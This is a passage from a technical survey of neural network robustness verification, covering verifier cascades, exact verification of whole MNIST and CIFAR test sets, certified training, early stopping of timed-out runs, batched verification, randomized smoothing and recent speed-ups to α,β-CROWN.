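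*Cascading Robustness Verification* shows that a cascade of incomplete verifiers verifies at least as many images as its best member, because an image counts as verified if any member proves it robust. For the same reason, one unsound member can add false proofs to the total.

In the paper's MNIST example, a fast method based on linear programming proved 14% of the inputs robust. A slower method based on semidefinite programming, which gives tighter bounds, proved 22% in 156 minutes. The cascade, which ran the slow method only on inputs the fast one hadn't proved, reached 36% in 72 minutes. The figures suggest that the two methods proved different inputs, and according to the paper, the slow one often failed to converge. If every input took equally long, skipping 14% of them would save only about 14% of the slow method's time. The cascade saved 54%, so the skipped inputs probably included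 many of the slowest.

An extra stage saves time only if the share of images it settles is larger than its running time divided by the running time of the stage those images skip. For example, bounds that take a tenth as long as the next method must settle more than a tenth of the images. The paper's cascade has no attack stage, so inputs with counterexamples go through every verifier without a proof. In the MNIST example, at most 48% of the inputs were robust, so the slow method spent time on at least 52% that it could not prove robust. An attack at the start would have removed many of them.

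### Whole test sets

Researchers verified whole test sets early in the field's history. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, expressed each verification problem as a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Only unstable ReLUs need such a variable, which is 0 or 1 depending on which of its two states the ReLU is in. To identify stable units, the verifier first computes rough limits on each unit's input by interval arithmetic. It solves a linear program for tighter limits only if the rough ones leave the unit unstable. Without the rough first step, the average time on one network rose from 3.5 to 7.8 seconds per image.

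For each of two MNIST networks, the verifier reached a definite result for all 10,000 test images in about 10 hours on eight CPUs. For one of them, a convolutional network with certified training, 4.38% of the images were misclassified or had a counterexample at ε = 0.1, and the verifier proved the other 95.62% robust. This was the first exact figure of its kind for an MNIST classifier. A strong attack alone found a failure rate of 4.11%, missing 27 images.

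The table gives some of their other results on full test sets, converted from error rates to shares of all images. A range means that some images reached the 1,200-second time limit.

| Network and training | ReLUs | ε | Accuracy | Robust share of all images | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST convolutional, certified | 4,804 | 0.1 | 98.11% | 95.62% | 3.5 s |
| MNIST convolutional, adversarial | 4,804 | 0.1 | 99.04% | 92.79% to 95.79% | 135.7 s |
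| MNIST fully connected, certified | 500 | 0.1 | 95.82% | 69.19% to 85.64% | 312.4 s |
| MNIST convolutional, certified | 4,804 | 0.4 | 73.87% | 51.02% | 5.1 s |
| CIFAR-10 residual, certified | 107,496 | 8/255 | 27.07% | 22.40% to 22.71% | 15.2 s |

The smallest network was the slowest to verify, and the largest took 15 seconds per image. The first two networks have the same architecture, but the adversarially trained one averaged 546 unstable units per image and the other averaged 121. At 135.7 seconds per image, 10,000 images take about 377 hours instead of 10.

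The run of α,β-CROWN on six full test sets, described earlier, applied the same approach on a larger scale. Papers on certified training commonly report verified accuracy over a whole test or validation set. For example, *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) uses α,β-CROWN to certify its networks on the validation sets. Tuning such networks would multiply the computation, because each candidate setting needs its own evaluation. In their study of certified training, Kaulen and colleagues therefore score the candidates with an incomplete verifier that needs little compute.

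### Training networks to be easy to verify

The simplest form of certified training is interval bound propagation (IBP). At each training step, a program passes the box of allowed pixel values through the network as one interval per unit, calculates the worst possible margin at the output, and adjusts the weights to raise it. Training with tighter bounding methods produced worse networks. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, attributes this to the loose intervals being smoother and more continuous, and so easier to optimise.

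Pure IBP costs a lot of accuracy, so newer methods mix it with adversarial training. One of them, CC-IBP, calculates the training loss from a weighted average:

(1 − α) × margins under attack + α × lower bounds on the margins from IBP.

With α = 0 this is adversarial training, and with α = 1 it is pure IBP. De Palma also trains the new network to imitate the internal features of an adversarially trained teacher network. Melis and colleagues instead train the new network so that its class probabilities on attacked images match the teacher's on the original images. In their comparison, this gave up to 5.40 percentage points higher certified accuracy than imitating features.

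These methods reduce the loss of accuracy but do not remove it. De Palma writes that "verifiability still comes at a significant cost in standard performance". In the extreme case in the last row of the table above, Tjeng and colleagues settled almost every image for a network that misclassified 73% of the unperturbed images. In a more recent CIFAR-10 comparison by Mao and colleagues at ε = 2/255, the best certified network was about 12 percentage points less accurate than the network with standard training.

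Whether that exchange is worthwhile depends on how often someone attacks the inputs. Let q be the share of inputs attacked, and suppose every attack on the standard network succeeds. The standard network is then right on 91.27% × (1 − q) of inputs, and the certified one on at least 78.82% × (1 − q) + 64.41% × q, where 64.41% is its verified accuracy. The certified network is therefore right more often once q exceeds about 16%. If the standard network withstands some attacks, the threshold is higher. Rare attacks can still justify the exchange if the errors they cause are much more harmful than ordinary ones.

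A full-test-set result also covers only the retrained network, not the more accurate network that a user might otherwise have chosen.

### Stopping runs that will time out

Unresolved runs can take up most of the computing time, so predicting them and stopping them early saves a lot of it. Kaulen and colleagues check each run every ten seconds. A random forest, which combines the predictions of 200 decision trees, estimates the probability that the run will reach the 600-second limit without an answer. If that probability is above 99%, the program stops the run and returns "unknown".

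Some of the forest's inputs describe the instance, such as the first bounds on the margin, the number of unstable units and how close the attack came to succeeding. Others describe progress, such as the number of parts that branch and bound has created, the fraction already verified and the current bound on the margin. Each checkpoint has its own forest, because progress that is a good sign after 20 seconds is a bad sign after 500.

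The method cut running time by an average of 64% across 11 benchmarks and three verifiers, though not every verifier could run every benchmark. Among runs that lasted more than ten seconds, it identified an average of 84% of timeouts and mistook an average of 5% of solvable instances for timeouts. Many solvable instances finish sooner, so the method loses much less than 5% of all answers.

Lowering the 99% threshold saves more time and loses more answers. The table adds up the results for α,β-CROWN over all 11 benchmarks.

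| Threshold for stopping | GPU hours | Answers lost, of 5,785 |
|---|---|---|
| No early stopping | 326 | 0 |
| 99% | 71 | 17 |
| 90% | 49 | 41 |
| 50% | 35 | 160 |

At the 99% threshold, early stopping lost the most answers with α,β-CROWN on the Conv Small benchmark (10) and with VeriNet on the Marabou benchmark (8). On Conv Small, the forest's training data contained almost no timeouts, and early stopping saved about a quarter of a GPU hour, a small saving for 10 lost answers.

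A shorter time limit is simpler than predicting which runs to stop early, and on some benchmarks it works nearly as well. On the Marabou benchmark, prediction cut α,β-CROWN's time to 2.5 GPU hours and lost one answer, which is little better than the ten-second limit considered earlier. Prediction is more useful when many instances are slow but solvable. On the 5×100 network, it saved 30% of the time and kept all 868 answers, many of which a short limit would have lost.

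A stopped run counts as unresolved, like any other timeout. Suppose that without early stopping, a sample of 100 images would give 50 proofs, 30 counterexamples and 20 unresolved images. If early stopping cuts off one run that would have ended in a proof, the range for the robust share widens from 50–70% to 49–70%. The lower bound is still valid, because the forest predicts only whether a run will finish and its prediction never counts as a proof. Dropping the stopped runs from the total would bring back the bias described earlier.

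The 64% saving doesn't count the time needed to produce training data. Kaulen and colleagues simulated the method on runs they had already recorded in full, training the forests on four fifths of the instances and testing them on the rest. Training a forest took less than a quarter of a second, but a new study would need full-length runs to train it on. On ResNet 2B, early stopping saved 72% of α,β-CROWN's running time. If a researcher ran 200 of 1,000 images in full and saved 72% on the other 800, the overall saving would be about 57%, provided that 200 images were enough for training. A sample of 100 images usually has too few timeouts to train a forest, so a study of that size would need existing recorded runs on the same network.

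### Proving several images together

Verifiers normally start again for each image. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, share part of the work between images on which the network computes in similar ways. Their verifier, BaVerLy, extends the program by Tjeng and colleagues and handles one class at a time:

1. Run the network once on each image and record which ReLUs are active. Two images are similar if few ReLUs differ.
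2. Choose a batch size and form a group of similar images up to that size.
3. Compute bounds for each image separately, up to a middle layer of the network.
4. From that layer onwards, search for a point within any of the images' bounds that leads to a wrong class.
5. If there is none, every image in the group is robust. Otherwise the solver identifies the image whose bounds contain the point. BaVerLy checks that image on its own and continues with the rest of the group.

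The point found in step 5 may be a false alarm, because the bounds at the middle layer can include values that no allowed input produces. The separate check determines whether it is, so BaVerLy is still complete and each image gets its own verdict.

The images have to join at a middle layer because their pixels differ too much at the input. Even the closest pair of MNIST test images differs by 0.33 in at least one pixel, far more than the usual radius. Deeper layers discard details that don't affect the class, so images of the same digit become more alike there.

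In their main experiment, Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen compared BaVerLy with Tjeng and colleagues' verifier, run on one image at a time, on four MNIST networks and one CIFAR-10 network. For each network, they used the first 100 images from each of four classes. BaVerLy was 2.3 times as fast on average, ranging from 1.4 to 4.1. The largest gain was on images of the digit 1, where the total time fell from 23.6 to 5.8 hours.

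A set of images of one digit supports claims only about that digit. A researcher who wants to estimate the share of robust images in the whole test set should draw a random sample first and then let the verifier group it, since grouping doesn't change the verdicts. For a study of 100 images, the more relevant speed-ups therefore come from a second experiment, which used the first 100 test images of all classes. With only about ten images per class, BaVerLy was 1.4 to 2.6 times as fast. As the set grew from 10 to 1,000 images, the time per image fell by a factor of up to 4, although this test used a tiny radius of 0.00001.

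Batching is counterproductive when the group is too large or too varied, because the combined bounds become loose, more ReLUs become unstable and the solver produces more false alarms. BaVerLy adjusts the batch size during the run, based on how many images it verifies per second at each size. When the researchers instead chose sizes at random up to 16, one network took 640 minutes instead of 143. Joining the images at the input layer was even worse. In ten hours, that version processed about 75 of 98 images and proved at most two robust, while the normal version reached a verdict on all 98 in under an hour and a half. Images on which the network has low confidence also tend to need a separate check.

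Switching to a faster verifier may save more time than batching, though Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen did not compare BaVerLy with α,β-CROWN. On networks called Conv Small, α,β-CROWN took 1.3 GPU hours for 980 images at ε = 0.12, while BaVerLy took about as long for 100 images at ε = 0.05. The comparison is rough because the networks' training and the hardware differ.

### Randomized smoothing

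Randomized smoothing has a cost per image that the user sets in advance. It replaces the network f with a new classifier g, which returns the class that f predicts most often on copies of the image with random Gaussian noise. If f returns that class with a probability of at least p_A, and p_A is above one half, then g's answer cannot change within a straight-line distance of

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p_A),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. A program estimates p_A by running f on many noisy copies and taking a lower confidence limit, such as the Clopper-Pearson one. With σ = 0.25 and p_A = 0.9, R is 0.32.

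Smoothing doesn't depend on the number of unstable units, so it works on networks far too large for branch and bound. But its guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier g, and the base network f may still be fragile. The guarantee is also probabilistic. If each certificate has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, 10,000 certificates could include about ten false ones.

Smoothing also certifies a region of a different shape, a ball rather than a box. De Palma notes that smoothing is most effective for straight-line distance. The corners of the box with ε = 0.1 around an MNIST image are 0.1 × √784 = 2.8 from its centre, so a ball of radius 0.32 contains no box larger than ε = 0.011. A percentage from smoothing is therefore not comparable with the share of images verified for the box at ε = 0.1.

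At 2,000 network runs per image, as in the earlier ImageNet example, smoothing would take 100 million runs for the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. Studies of smoothing therefore often certify only a subset, so their percentages also have sampling error.

### Faster verifiers and the size of samples

Verifiers are also getting faster. Clip-and-Verify, which Zhou and colleagues added to α,β-CROWN in 2025, makes more use of each split in branch and bound. Each split places a condition on a unit, and the verifier's bounds turn that condition into a linear inequality on the pixels. Clip-and-Verify uses the inequality to cut away part of the box or to tighten the limits on the inner units directly. Earlier versions kept those limits fixed after the start because recomputing them was too slow. In one example, updating the limits after shrinking the box took 0.3 seconds, compared with 10 seconds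 for recomputing them in full.

On a benchmark of neural network controllers, one variant cut the number of parts by 96%, from 142 million to 5.3 million. Running time fell by only 27%, because each part took longer. On another benchmark, the same variant halved the number of parts but took 80% longer, so running time is a better measure of savings than the number of parts.

The next table shows the effect on image benchmarks. Both versions also use BICCOS, an earlier technique for tightening bounds. The upper limit is the highest share of images that could be robust. The times are averages over verified images only.

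| Benchmark | Verified before | Verified with clipping | Upper limit | Time before | Time with clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 60.5% | 65.5% | 84.0% | 8.8 s | 8.2 s |
| TinyImageNet | 69.0% | 72.0% | 78.5% | 9.7 s | 10.5 s |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B-Adv | 51.0% | 51.5% | 65.0% | 10.8 s | 7.7 s |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv | 48.5% | 48.5% | 50.0% | 3.9 s | 3.1 s |

On TinyImageNet the average time rose even though the verifier improved, probably because the newly proved images were harder than the rest.

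So far, these gains have not led to larger samples in comparisons of verifiers. The CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks each have 200 instances. *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (October 2026) compares a new verifier with α,β-CROWN on 300 MNIST and 200 CIFAR-10 images. The contest's six-hour cap also limits sample sizes, because a faster verifier finishes sooner but doesn't get more images.

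Researchers have mostly used the extra speed to solve more of the same instances and to attempt harder ones. On one problem about the stability of a drone controller, α,β-CROWN ran out of time after three days without clipping and finished in 29 hours with it. The harder instances don't always involve larger networks. Tjeng and colleagues verified a network with more than 100,000 ReLUs in 2017, while newer benchmarks include vision transformers, which are difficult to verify at any size.

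The size of the unresolved gap determines whether a larger sample would be a better use of the speed. On CIFAR-100 the gap is 18.5 points, while the sampling error for 200 images is about 7 points either way, so it makes sense to resolve more of the same images first. On CNN-A-Adv the gap is only 1.5 points and the sampling error is again about 7, so more images would help much more. If the rest of the CIFAR-10 test set behaved like the sample, the proofs for all 10,000 images would take about four hours, and about 150 unresolved runs of 200 seconds each would add about eight hours.
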